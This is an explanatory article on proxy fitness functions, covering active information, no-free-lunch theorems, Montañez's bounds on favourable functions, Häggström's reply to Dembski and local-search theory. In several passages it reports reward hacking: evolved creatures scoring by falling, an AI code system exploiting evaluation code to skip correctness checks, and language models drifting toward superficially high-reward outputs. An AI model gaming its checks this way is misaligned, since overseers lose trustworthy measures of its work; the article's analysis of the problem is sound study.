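# Proxy fitness functions: when optimising a stand-in objective yields the intended property

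## Targets, proxies and the blind-sampling baseline

A proxy fitness function is a score that a computer search optimises in place of the property its designer wants. Designers use proxies because the property itself is often hard to measure, or too slow to measure thousands of times. Sometimes the search produces the intended property, but it can also produce only a high score. This problem arises in evolutionary computation, where the better-scoring programs and designs reproduce, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. AI safety researchers study one part of it as reward hacking, in which a program gets a high reward while failing to do what the designer intended.

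Karl Sims ran into this problem in work he published in 1994. He was evolving animated creatures, built from blocks, in a physics simulator, and he wanted them to find ways of moving over land. His program scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how this produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to carry the motion further. Falling turned a tall body's potential energy into speed, which was all the program scored. Sims had to give each creature time to settle before the scoring began.

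Repairs of this kind do not always work. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, but a tall tower could score well without moving. He changed the score to the height of whichever block had started lowest. Evolution then produced long poles that kicked off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot into the air. Lehman and colleagues' 27 anecdotes show that a sensible-looking score can fail badly, but not how often proxies fail, because the team chose them from more than 90 submissions for being surprising.

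Current AI systems also show gaps between proxy and target. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming issues from real open-source projects, and automated tests decide whether an AI-written fix counts as correct. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects judged whether they would accept fixes that had passed. They reviewed 296 contributions and, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, would have rejected about half of those that passed. The review covered only 95 of the 500 issues, so the exact share is uncertain. The results also don't show whether optimising for the tests widened the gap or whether it already existed.

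### Search space, target and score

The *search space*, written Ω, is the set of all candidates a search could examine. It might contain every body Sims's program could build, or every string of twenty zeros and ones. The *target set* T is the set of candidates in Ω that have the intended property. If the property comes in degrees, as good walking does, the designer sets a threshold and T contains every candidate above it. A *fitness function* gives each candidate a number, and an evolutionary search uses these numbers to decide which candidates to keep and vary. The function is a *proxy* when it measures something other than the intended property.

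*Blind sampling* draws candidates uniformly at random, with replacement, and ignores their scores. It is always available and requires no knowledge of the problem, so a proxy that cannot beat it adds nothing.

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) describes search in these terms and adds that the target's location is hidden and that any information about it reaches the search only through the score.

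A *genetic algorithm* shows this clearly. *The Gopher Grounds*, by Kamath, Zhao and colleagues, uses the following loop. Here it runs on eight-bit strings, with the number of ones as the fitness.

1. The algorithm fills a population with random strings and scores them.
2. It picks two parents by a "roulette wheel". A string's chance is proportional to its score, so a string with six ones is twice as likely to become a parent as a string with three. Say the wheel stops at 11100010 and 00011011, which have four ones each.
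3. Recombination cuts both parents at the same position and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. A cut in the middle gives 11101011, with six ones.
4. Mutation changes one position at random. A change to the fourth bit gives 11111011, with seven ones; a change to the first would have lost one.
5. The child joins the next generation. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until that generation is as large as the last one, which it then replaces.
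6. After a set number of generations, or once some score passes a threshold, the algorithm returns the best-scoring string it has met.

None of these steps uses the target set, so the loop would run the same way if the designer wanted strings with some other property.

Reinforcement learning works differently but has the same gap between target and proxy. An agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action according to its *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. It then receives a numerical *reward*. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more probable. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the text it writes. The reward used in training is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* would express what the designer wants, but usually nobody can compute it. *Reward Hacking in the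 Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a proxy reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ranking of outputs. This standard is strict, since ranking a single pair of outputs in the wrong order makes a proxy misspecified.

The ranking matters here, rather than the scores themselves, because different scores can pick out the same best candidate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying every score by the same positive constant, and adding another constant, leaves the set of top candidates unchanged. The scores can still affect the search. If we add 100 to every score in the example above, the string with six ones is still the best, but roulette-wheel selection makes it only about 3 per cent more likely to reproduce than the string with three.

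### Measuring the gain over blind sampling

The chance that one blind draw lands in the target is the target's share of the space:

p = |T| / |Ω|

A guided search changes its odds as it goes, so its success needs an average. Let P₁(T) be the probability that its first query, meaning the first candidate it examines, lies in the target, P₂(T) the same for the second, and so on up to the n-th. The *per-query success* is the expected value of their average:

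q = E[ (P₁(T) + P₂(T) + … + Pₙ(T)) / n ]

The expectation is taken over all the randomness in the search. It differs from the chance of hitting the target at least once, which rises with the length of the run even when the method is poor. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) give another reason to prefer the average, which is that genetic algorithms often examine the same candidate repeatedly and a per-query measure can handle such repeats.

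*Active information* compares the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale, in bits:

active information = log₂(q / p)

Montañez and colleagues illustrate guided search with a shopper picking bananas. The shopper wants good taste but selects by appearance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 per cent of the bananas on a shelf taste good, but 60 per cent of those that look neither underripe nor overripe do. Then p is 0.2, q is 0.6, and the proxy provides log₂(q/p) = log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

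Search problems of practical interest have far smaller targets. If exactly one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) strings of twenty bits is the target, blind sampling has p = 2⁻²⁰. A search with q = 2⁻¹⁰ succeeds on one query in 1,024 on average, and its active information is log₂(2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻²⁰) = 10 bits. Montañez interprets this as the search performing like a blind sampler in a smaller space. Ten bits shrink the space by a factor of 2¹⁰, from about a million strings to 1,024, with the target still inside. Active information can also be negative. A search with q = 2⁻²³ has −3 bits, so it performs like a blind sampler in a space eight times as large as the real one.

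A ratio suits such problems better than a difference. In the twenty-bit example, the search is 1,024 times as likely as blind sampling to succeed on each query, even though q exceeds p by less than 0.001. A designer can't use this arithmetic to find a score that gives a ten-bit advantage, and Montañez's theorems strictly limit how common such scores can be.

### Order and task alignment

In an experiment on simulated traps, Kamath and colleagues separate two properties of a fitness function. *Order* is regularity in how the scores are spread over the search space, typically with similar candidates having similar scores. *Task alignment* is the degree to which the function gives higher scores to candidates that have the intended property. A function can have either one without the other, even when the candidates are just four-bit strings and 1111 is the only target.

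When the score is the number of ones, each bit that changes from 0 to 1 raises the score by one and brings the string one step closer to the target.

To build a proxy that has only order, we can draw one of the sixteen strings at random as a template and score every string by the number of positions where it matches the template. If the template is 0101, then 0101 scores 4, 0100 scores 3, and 1010 scores 0. Changing one bit always changes the score by exactly one, so the proxy is about as ordered as it can be. But the target, 1111, scores 2, which is the average over all sixteen strings. A search that climbs this score ends at the template, 0101. A random template is 1111 one time in sixteen, so the search reaches the target exactly as often as a single blind draw does.

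An example with alignment alone gives every string a fixed random score between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the score of the target, 1111. The target then outscores every other string, but the scores of 0111 and 0000 carry no information about which is closer to it. The scores identify the target once a search draws it, but until then they give the search no advantage over blind sampling.

*Generating the Gopher's Grounds* (Zhao, Kamath and colleagues), an expanded version of the same work, calls a function correctly aligned only if it is also ordered, which rules out the last example by definition. The earlier usage is more helpful because the two defects need different repairs. A score that is ordered but not aligned measures the wrong thing, whereas one that is aligned but not ordered measures the right thing without guiding the search towards it.

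### How a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once the measure itself is optimised. The law covers many kinds of case, and per-query success helps to distinguish them.

Some proxies give the search no guidance. Random scores are the simplest example, and the randomly drawn template does no better on average. Here q equals p and the active information is zero. This failure is easy to overlook because the search still returns a winner with a high score.

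Other proxies guide the search to the wrong place. *Modeling epigenetic evolutionary algorithms* (2021) includes a four-bit example of the "deceptive" functions that David Goldberg proposed in 1989. The string 0000 has the highest score, 5, and every other string scores its number of ones, so 1111 scores 4. Let 0000 be the target. From any string with two or three ones, the only single-bit changes that raise the score are those that add another one. A search that accepts only improvements therefore climbs to 1111 and stays there. Every candidate it then examines has three ones, so its chance of finding the target on each of those queries is zero, against one in sixteen for a blind draw. The function has order and gives the target the top score, but that order does not lead towards the target.

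Sims's search also missed its target, producing creatures that fell instead of walking, though it is less clear that it did worse than blind sampling. A randomly assembled body almost never walks, so the baseline was already close to zero. The baseline may have been higher for a more recent search by Sakana AI, a company that combined evolutionary search with language models to write faster code for graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's admission that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and in some cases avoided the correctness check.

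Flawed proxies are hardest to detect when they guide optimisation well at first and later stop tracking the target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this pattern in language model training, where outputs with high proxy reward tend to be better early on, but optimisation then moves the model towards outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. Measuring the correlation between proxy and target beforehand offers limited protection, because the measurement covers only the candidates sampled, and optimisation moves towards candidates unlike them.

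Not every proxy ends this way. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if the proxy and the true value sit on a common scale and differ by at most ε for every candidate, then the candidate with the best proxy score (the winner) falls short of the truly best candidate by at most 2ε. The truly best candidate's proxy score is at most ε below its true value, the winner's proxy score is at least as high, and the winner's true value is at most ε below that. The condition is demanding because the error bound must hold for every candidate. A small error on the tested examples is much weaker evidence, since the search may end among candidates that nobody tested.

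A single value of q can hide the point at which the proxy and the target diverge. Suppose blind sampling succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and a search of 1,000 queries succeeds at a rate of 20 per cent in its first half and 0.1 per cent in its second. Its overall per-query success rate is about 10 per cent, a gain of 3.3 bits over blind sampling. But in the second half the search succeeded at only a tenth of the blind-sampling rate, and the designer takes the winner from that half if the proxy score was still rising.

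## Theorems on how rarely a fitness function beats blind sampling

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1997, is the best-known limit on how much a fitness function can help a search. Under the theorem, no search method finds high scores faster than blind sampling when performance is averaged over every possible fitness function. Montañez later proved a limit closer to a designer's problem, because it caps the share of fitness functions that can help a search reach a given target.

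### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the search space Ω is finite and every score comes from a finite set S, so there are |S|^|Ω| possible fitness functions. The theorem covers any search that examines candidates one at a time, chooses each one using only the scores it has already recorded, and never examines the same candidate twice. For any outcome that depends only on the first k scores, such as at least one of them exceeding a threshold, the probability averaged over all the functions is the same for every such search. Blind sampling without repeats is one of these searches, so none of the others beats it on average.

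Two-bit strings are enough to show why. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 can each score 0 or 1, there are 2⁴ = 16 fitness functions. If a search examines 00 first and finds a score of 1, eight of those functions remain possible. A search that climbs towards better scores would next try a neighbour such as 01, which scores 1 under four of the eight. The opposite string, 11, also scores 1 under four of the eight, so the good score at 00 gives no reason to prefer either move.

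Olle Häggström's *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007) turns this reasoning into a short general proof. Picking one function at random from all |S|^|Ω| is the same as choosing each candidate's score independently, with every score equally likely. The scores already recorded therefore give no information about the remaining ones, and the rule for choosing the next candidate cannot affect what score turns up there. The proof also works when the scores are not equally likely, as long as shuffling them among the candidates leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Häggström compares the situation to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled, face-down deck, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

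The theorem fixes only a search's average performance across functions. A search could reach that average by doing slightly better than blind sampling on most functions and much worse on a few. The theorem also concerns finding high scores, whereas someone choosing a proxy wants to find a target that the scores may not track.

### The Famine of Forte

In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez considers every pairing of a target of fixed size with a source of information about it, such as a fitness function, encoded as a bit string of limited length. He proves that for any search algorithm, at most a fraction p/q_min of these pairs give a per-query success rate of at least q_min, where p is the success rate of blind sampling.

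That result lets both the target and the fitness function vary, but a designer usually has one target in mind. Montañez and colleagues therefore keep the target T and the algorithm fixed, and vary only the fitness function, over some finite set of functions. They define the algorithm's *bias* towards T as its average per-query success over that set, minus p. If the functions in the set help the algorithm reach T on average, the bias is positive, and if they lead it away, the bias is negative. Their bound is:

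share of functions with q ≥ q_min ≤ (p + bias) / q_min

When the bias is zero, this becomes |T| / (q_min |Ω|).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how many members of a group can be far above the group's average. If a hundred people own one coin each on average, at most ten of them can own ten or more, because ten people with ten coins each would own all hundred coins. The same reasoning applies to the share s of functions whose per-query success is at least q_min. These functions contribute at least s × q_min to the average over the whole set, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. The average is p + bias, by the definition of bias. So s × q_min is at most p + bias, and dividing by q_min gives the bound.

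A gain of b bits over blind sampling means that q is 2ᵇ times p. Setting q_min to 2ᵇp in the zero-bias bound shows that the share of fitness functions that achieve this gain is at most 2⁻ᵇ, so each further bit halves the maximum share.

Return to the single target among the strings of twenty bits, where p is 2⁻²⁰, and suppose the designer wants a per-query success of at least 2⁻¹⁰. The share of functions that can provide it is at most 2⁻²⁰ / 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Other thresholds give these limits:

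| Per-query success of at least | Gain over blind sampling | Largest possible share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0 bits | all of them |
| 2⁻¹⁹ | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 |
| 2⁻¹ | 19 bits | 1 in 524,288 |

These are upper limits, and the true shares may be much smaller. If a limit were reached, with one function in 1,024 giving a success of exactly 2⁻¹⁰, those functions would account for the whole average, so the search would never examine the target under any other function in the set.

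An ordinary genetic algorithm meets the zero-bias condition for many sets of functions. Its random initialisation, and the crossover and mutation described earlier, treat 1s and 0s alike at every position. If the set of functions has the same symmetry, as the set of all possible functions does, then averaged over the set, the algorithm is equally likely to examine any string, so its average success on any target is exactly p. The bound also allows repeated queries, unlike the form of the no-free-lunch theorem given above.

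Montañez (2013) proved an earlier version of this result in *Bounding the Number of Favorable Functions in Stochastic Search*. He kept the search fixed and considered every possible target set, whatever its size. At most a 2⁻ᵇ share of target sets allow a gain of b bits or more, provided b is at least 2 and the space has at least 19 candidates. But most subsets of a space contain about half of it, and a blind draw succeeds about half the time on a target that large. No search can gain much more than one bit there, so the rarity might have come only from counting so many easy problems. The Famine of Forte avoids this weakness by fixing the size of the target, which can be as small as a single candidate, and the same 2⁻ᵇ limit still holds.

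According to the 2013 paper, a person who chooses the target after seeing what the search does can produce up to log₂|Ω| bits of apparent gain. In the twenty-bit space, a search that only ever examines one string appears to gain all 20 bits if somebody then names that string as the target. Montañez advises researchers who study what genetic algorithms can achieve to account for the information that their own choice of target adds.

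Montañez shows that, for a given algorithm, a single fitness function can raise the per-query success to q_min for at most 1/q_min single-candidate targets, which limits how widely a designer can reuse it. The algorithm's chances of examining each candidate add up to 1, so at most 1,024 candidates can have a chance of 2⁻¹⁰ or more. That number stays the same however large the space is. It is about a tenth of a per cent of the strings in the twenty-bit space and about one in a billion in a forty-bit space.

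### Why search and learning need bias

A search or learning program without any bias is useless. Tom Mitchell made this argument about learning in 1980. Suppose a program has the correct yes-or-no labels for 90 items and must predict the labels of ten more. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label those ten, and all of them fit the 90 known labels equally well. For any one new item, half of these labellings give "yes" and half give "no", so a program that requires only agreement with the known labels can only guess. To do better it needs a bias, a preference for some labellings over others, perhaps because they are simpler or fit what people already know about the subject.

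Montañez and colleagues extend this to search in general. They define an algorithm's bias towards a target as its average chance of success per query, over a collection of fitness functions, minus p, the chance under blind sampling. An algorithm with zero bias therefore does exactly as well as blind sampling on average. Their more substantial result is that, for any algorithm and any collection of fitness functions, the biases towards all targets of a given size add up to zero. Every query examines exactly one candidate, so an algorithm that examines some candidates more often than blind sampling does must examine others less often. A designer who improves a search for one kind of target therefore makes it worse for others, and the improvement is useful only if the bias favours the right target.

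Weighting the fitness functions at random, so that some turn up more often than others, does not help either. Montañez and colleagues prove that if the original set has no bias towards the target, the share of weightings that produce a bias of at least q_min is again at most p/q_min. To choose a weighting that helps, the designer would still need to know which functions to favour.

How much success a given amount of knowledge can buy is the subject of another theorem in *The Famine of Forte*. It uses *mutual information*, which here is the number of bits by which the scores reduce uncertainty about where the target is. If the target is equally likely to be any set of its size, then:

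average per-query success ≤ (mutual information + 1) / log₂(1/p)

For one target among 2²⁰ strings, the bound's denominator is 20 bits. If the scores carry 5 bits of information about the target's location, the average success cannot exceed 6/20, or 30 per cent. The bound is loose when the scores carry little information. With none, it gives 5 per cent, although the real figure is about one in a million. A proxy can beat blind sampling on average only if its scores depend on where the target is.

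Montañez and Bill Zhu have since extended this way of counting to different kinds of tasks. Their 2026 paper, "Measuring Task Difficulty via Information Costs", uses bits as a common unit for the information each task requires. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Harvey Mudd Professor George Montañez Wins Best Presentation Award for AI Research*, the aim is to compare difficulty directly across areas such as molecular biology, genetic algorithms and AI models. One application is measuring how much information AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, gets from being given the rules of its games.

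### Häggström's objection

Häggström's article responds to William Dembski, who used the theorems to argue against evolution by natural selection in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). Dembski advocates intelligent design, the view that complex organisms show signs of an intelligent designer and could not have arisen through natural laws alone. He assumed that blind search could never find the DNA of a complex animal, and argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that no other search, including natural selection, could be expected to do better. If evolution had succeeded anyway, he reasoned, something must have matched the fitness landscape (the fitness function, pictured as terrain with the best candidates on the peaks) to the way evolution searches, and he attributed that match to intelligence. Dembski and Robert Marks also introduced active information, the measure of gain in bits that Montañez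 uses. The proofs above apply to searches in general and assume nothing about how life arose.

Häggström accepts the premise about blind search, and estimates that a random DNA sequence of up to three billion base pairs has at best a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing such an animal. He also accepts that natural selection would do no better if nature had drawn its fitness function at random from all possible ones. But he objects that real fitness functions look nothing like a random draw. In a random draw, two DNA sequences that differ at a single position are no more alike in fitness than two unrelated sequences, so changing one position in a healthy person's genome would be as bad as assembling a new genome from scratch. Häggström points out that human DNA mutates so often that none of us would be alive if this were the case. Real fitness functions have what he calls *clustering*, where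 similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, and this lets a search make progress in small steps.

A defender of Dembski could answer that the theorem averages over all landscapes, including the clustered ones, and that this is the fairest assumption when nobody knows the real one. Häggström's 2005 preprint of *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* replies that clustered landscapes are such a small fraction of the total that they have almost no effect on the average. In the twenty-bit space, for example, with scores from 0 to 20, there are 21^1,048,576 possible fitness functions, a number with about 1.4 million digits. Only 2²⁰ of them, about a million, score strings by how well they match a template.

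Häggström adds a thought experiment. Suppose we measure fitness at a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences, with each pair far from all the others, and find that neighbours nearly always have similar fitness while fitness varies widely between pairs. Any scientist would conclude that the landscape is clustered. But under the random-draw assumption, we could infer nothing about the rest of the landscape from those measurements, however many pairs we checked. The assumption is a poor way to represent ignorance about the landscape because it rules out learning from such evidence.

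The two sides also disagree about what evolution's success implies. Häggström quotes the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who asked where the landscapes that suit natural selection came from. Dembski's answer was a designer. Häggström's is that like causes tend to have like consequences, a pattern that is common throughout nature and has ordinary physical explanations. In *On the Futility of Blind Search* (1998), the computer scientist Joseph Culberson suggested that evolving complex, orderly organisms is easier than solving the hardest optimisation problems, so evolution's success is no reason to expect genetic algorithms to optimise everything well.

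### Clustering does not point at a given target

Häggström's objection defeats the use of a uniform average as a model of nature, but it does not imply that a clustered fitness function will lead a search to whatever target a designer has in mind. In a footnote to the preprint, he grants the related point that clustering alone does not guarantee that natural selection can climb to the high peaks.

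The template scores from the four-bit example show how large the gap can be. Let the target now be the string of twenty ones, and let the set of fitness functions contain the score for each of the 2²⁰ possible templates. Every function in this set is highly clustered, and shuffling the scores among the strings would destroy the clustering, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to the set. A hill-climbing search can therefore reach high scores far faster than blind sampling, whichever template determines the scores.

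The bound on favourable functions does apply. The set contains every template, so it has the symmetry described above, and a genetic algorithm that starts from random strings has zero bias towards the string of ones. Its per-query success, averaged over the set, is 2⁻²⁰, the same as for blind sampling. At most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 templates can give a ten-bit gain. With nearly all the templates, the search would score well but have almost no advantage over blind sampling in finding the string of ones.

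Both arguments are correct, because they concern different targets. Häggström discusses how evolution reaches high fitness, where the target depends on the score itself. Clustering then helps directly, since a good candidate is likely to have better ones nearby. A designer with a proxy wants something other than the score. Clustering still helps the search find high-scoring candidates, but whether those candidates include the target depends on task alignment. For this reason, Kamath and colleagues later tested Häggström's claim with simulated traps. Dembski's argument still fails. As Häggström notes, showing that natural selection cannot climb real fitness landscapes requires studying realistic models of them, and a uniform average over templates is no more realistic than a uniform average over everything.

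### Designers do not draw proxies at random

Favourable fitness functions are rare within the sets these theorems cover, but that does not make them hard to write. Almost no random sequence of letters is an English sentence, yet people write sentences easily. Similarly, a programmer can target the string of twenty ones with one line of code that counts the ones, even though at most one template in 1,024 would give an advantage of ten bits or more over blind sampling.

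Critics of no-free-lunch results have long made a similar point, that real problems do not come from a uniform distribution. Montañez replies that his bound avoids this criticism because it applies to the number of favourable problems, which stays small whatever the real distribution is. This is true, but a small group of functions can still account for most of the ones people use, if people choose them on purpose. Montañez also says that a search can expect a net gain only if the real distribution is weighted towards problems that suit it. Montañez and colleagues report James McDermott's argument that no-free-lunch results matter little for many practical problems, because people tailor their algorithms to the problems they have.

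The designer must have some knowledge of the target. Anyone who writes "count the ones" already has all 20 bits of information about where the target is and has no need to search. Proxies are useful when the designer has only partial knowledge. Karl Sims could not have written down the body of a creature that walks, but he knew that walking creatures cover ground, and he built his score from that. The theorems do not show how useful a single score like his is, because they limit the share of good functions in a large set. To find out, he would have to compare its per-query success with that of blind sampling.

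## How smooth structure helps a local search, and what it leaves undecided

Most evolutionary searches build new candidates by making small changes to good ones. This is *local search*, and a candidate's *neighbours* are those one small change away. For bit strings, the simplest version is hill climbing, which *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) calls randomized local search. Hill climbing starts from a random string, flips one randomly chosen bit, keeps the new string if its score is at least as high, and repeats.

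Suppose the target is the string of twenty ones and the score counts the ones. Blind sampling needs 2²⁰ draws on average, or about a million. Hill climbing needs about 58 evaluations. *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) proves the formula behind this figure for any score that rises whenever a 0 becomes a 1. When i bits are wrong, a random flip corrects one of them with probability i/20, so the next correction takes 20/i flips on average. A string with ten wrong bits therefore needs 20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 flips, or about 58.6. The number of wrong bits in a random start varies around ten, which lowers the average by half a flip.

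### Why the neighbours of a good string are worth trying

Hill climbing gains nearly all of its advantage late in the search:

| Wrong bits in the current string | Chance that a random neighbour is better | Chance that a blind draw is better |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | 41% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 1,048,576 |

When a string is poor, almost any other string is better, so a random draw from the whole space is more likely to find an improvement than a move to a neighbouring string. As the string improves, better strings become extremely rare in the whole space but remain fairly common among its neighbours.

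Wallace (2021) gives a general explanation in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*. He assigns each candidate a cost, which here is the number of wrong bits, with zero the best. Near the optimum, candidates become more numerous as the cost rises, so small improvements are more common than large ones, while small deteriorations are rarer than large ones. A search that favours small differences in cost therefore makes improvement more likely.

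If a 20-bit string has five wrong bits, flipping one bit leaves either four or six wrong. There are 4,845 strings with four wrong bits and 38,760 with six. A random draw from those two groups would find a better string 11 per cent of the time, against 0.6 per cent for a draw from the whole space. Flipping a random bit of the original string would find a better one 25 per cent of the time, because five of the twenty possible flips correct an error.

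Wallace proves that a random neighbour is at least as likely as a blind draw to be an improvement if four conditions hold. He also shows that dropping any one of them can reverse the result. The current cost is 25 in all his counterexamples. In all but the second, costs from 0 to 100 are equally common, so a blind draw improves on the current cost about 25 per cent of the time.

- Neighbours have similar costs. Wallace divides the chance that a neighbour's cost differs by a given amount by the same chance for a random candidate, and this ratio must not rise as the difference grows. If every neighbour's cost differed by exactly 26, none could be better.
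- Candidates become rarer towards the optimum, starting from at least twice the current cost. If half of all candidates were optimal, a blind draw would be better 62 per cent of the time, and a neighbour whose cost differed by one only 50 per cent.
- Neighbours are not skewed towards higher costs. If every neighbour cost exactly one more, none would be better.
- Neighbours do not share the current cost too often. If they all did, the search would never improve.

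Many practical problems come close to meeting these conditions because their cost is a sum of many terms and a small change affects only a few. Wallace's example is a logic puzzle with 50 true-or-false variables and 100 clauses. Each clause requires at least one of two statements about the variables to hold, each variable appears in four clauses, and the cost is the number of violated clauses. From a cost of 10, a random assignment has a 0.000043 probability of lowering the cost. The formulas in Wallace's appendix give a neighbour, which differs in one variable, a probability of about 0.13, some 3,000 times higher. Wallace's own figure of 0.76 cannot be right, because ten violated clauses contain at most 20 of the 50 variables, so at most 40 per cent of flips can repair anything. From a cost of 25, the most common value, the appendix formulas give a random assignment a 46 per cent chance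 of improvement and a neighbour 36 per cent.

A neighbour can be more likely than a blind draw to lower the cost and still lower it by less on average, because a successful blind draw may lower it by much more. Wallace considers a problem with 200 equally common cost levels in which neighbours differ by at most five. From a cost of 30, one blind draw lowers the cost by 2.3 on average, and one neighbour lowers it by 1.4. But local search builds on each improvement, and it reaches the optimum in about 27 steps, compared with 200 for blind sampling.

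He then proves that local search never needs more steps on average than blind sampling, provided that neighbours stay similar in cost all the way to the optimum, the optimum is no more common than any other cost on the way, and a few related conditions hold. The proof uses a simplified model in which the search has some chance of finding a better neighbour from every candidate short of the optimum. The theorem therefore does not cover dead ends, where every neighbour is worse, and real problems often have them.

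Yu and Qian (2014), in *The Sampling-and-Learning Framework*, compare a broader family of evolutionary searches with blind sampling. In each round the search labels the candidates it has scored as good or bad, learns a region that seems to contain the good ones, and draws its next candidates from that region with probability λ. Otherwise it draws from the whole space. The chance that one draw succeeds is

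(1 − λ) × p + λ × h

where p is the blind chance and h is the chance that a draw from the learned region succeeds. The search beats blind sampling only if h is larger than p on average. If the region misses the target altogether, h is zero and the search does worse than blind sampling.

The possible gain depends on the mistakes in the learned region. Yu and Qian test this on a smooth bowl in n dimensions, where a search succeeds if it gets within a tolerance α of the lowest value. Blind sampling needs up to about (1/α)^(n/2) evaluations. If the mistakes are unrelated to where the best candidates lie, the bound falls only to about (1/α)^((n−1)/2), because even a small area of wrongly included candidates can be much larger than a tiny target. If the region also never includes a bad candidate, though it may leave out good ones, the bound falls to roughly n × log(1/α). Yu and Qian acknowledge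 that these conditions are difficult to meet in practice.

Both papers define success by the score itself, not by a separate target.

### Four scores on the same strings

The target is still the string of twenty ones, and the count of ones is the ideal score for it. Suppose instead that the target scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Hill climbing then accepts every flip until it reaches the target, so it wanders at random and needs about 1.11 million evaluations on average. That is slightly worse than blind sampling, because single flips often undo one another. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) derives exact running times for a wider family of such functions. Designers can sometimes make such a function easier to search by adding rewards for partial progress.

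A deceptive trap is much worse. In a twenty-bit version of the earlier four-bit example, the target is the string of zeros, which scores 21, and every other string scores its number of ones. Hill climbing finds the target only if it starts there, or starts with a single one and happens to flip that bit first. Each has probability 2⁻²⁰, so about one run in 524,288 succeeds, however long the runs last. Restarting the search each time it reaches the string of ones would take about 30 million evaluations on average to find the target, nearly thirty times as many as blind sampling.

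The fourth score is the match with a random template, as in the earlier examples. It is as smooth as the count of ones, so hill climbing reaches its peak in about 58 evaluations, wherever the peak is. To find the chance that a given query hits the intended target, we can follow the search's errors instead of its strings:

1. For each string the search examines, mark the positions where it differs from the template. The score is 20 minus the number of marks, so it depends only on the pattern of marks.
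2. The search starts from a random string, so the first pattern is random too, whatever the template is.
3. Flipping a bit in the string adds or removes the mark at that position, and the search accepts or rejects the flip by the score alone. The patterns therefore follow the same probabilities for every template.
4. Each query is the template with its marked positions flipped. For any fixed pattern, the 2²⁰ possible templates produce the 2²⁰ possible strings, once each. If the template is uniformly random, so is the query.

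This holds for every query. Each hits a target set T with probability |T|/2²⁰, so the success rate per query, averaged over templates, equals that of blind sampling, as it does for the genetic algorithms discussed earlier. The derivation does not cover a search that always starts from the same string, because its first query is not random.

The probability of hitting the target varies greatly between templates. Once hill climbing has reached the peak, it examines only the peak's twenty neighbours. If the template is one bit away from the target, each of these queries hits the target with probability 1/20. For every other template the probability is zero. Since 20 of the 1,048,576 templates are one bit away, the average over all templates is 20/2²⁰ × 1/20 = 2⁻²⁰, which agrees with the derivation.

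For a single fixed template, hill climbing can do far worse than blind sampling. If the template is the exact opposite of the target, hill climbing can examine the target only at the very start, and it does so about 2.1 × 2⁻²⁰ times on average, however long the run. A thousand blind draws would examine it 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰ times on average, so the active information over a thousand queries is about −9 bits.

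In *A Gaussian Random Field Model of Smooth Fitness Landscapes*, Moraglio and Borenstein (2009) tested two kinds of local search and a genetic algorithm on random fitness functions over twelve-bit strings. They generated 50 functions at each of twelve levels of smoothness and ran each algorithm 100 times on each function. All three algorithms tended to find the best string faster on smoother functions, although the gains levelled off. At the two roughest levels, the genetic algorithm and one of the local searches did worse than random search.

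They then swapped the scores of the best and worst strings in a very smooth function. This changed only two of the 4,096 scores and barely changed the measured smoothness, but all three methods now needed more evaluations than random search, which takes 4,096 on average. A designer who measured only smoothness would not have detected that the search had become harder.

### Fitness-distance correlation

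A better measure of guidance would take the target's location into account. In 1995 Forrest and Jones proposed *fitness-distance correlation*, which compares each candidate's score with its distance from the best candidate. For bit strings, the distance is usually the number of positions that differ. The measure is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

covariance of score and distance / (standard deviation of score × standard deviation of distance)

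The ideal correlation is −1, where the score rises steadily as the distance falls. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) sets out the usual rule of thumb that a problem is easy at −0.15 or below and deceptive at 0.15 or above. Between those values, the score gives little guidance, although a plot of score against distance may still show a pattern. The correlation is −1 for the count of ones, very close to 0 for the spike, and very close to +1 for the trap.

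For a proxy, the correlation has to use distance to the intended target rather than to the highest-scoring string, because every template score has a correlation of −1 with distance to its own peak. If the target is D bits away from the template, the correlation is D/10 − 1. It is 0 when the template matches half of the target's bits and +1 when it matches none.

Even a strongly negative correlation does not guarantee success. When the template is two bits from the target, the correlation is −0.8, well inside the easy range, but hill climbing still ends at the template. The search examines the target about 0.1 times per run on average, far more often than blind sampling would in 58 draws, but does not return it because the target scores only 18.

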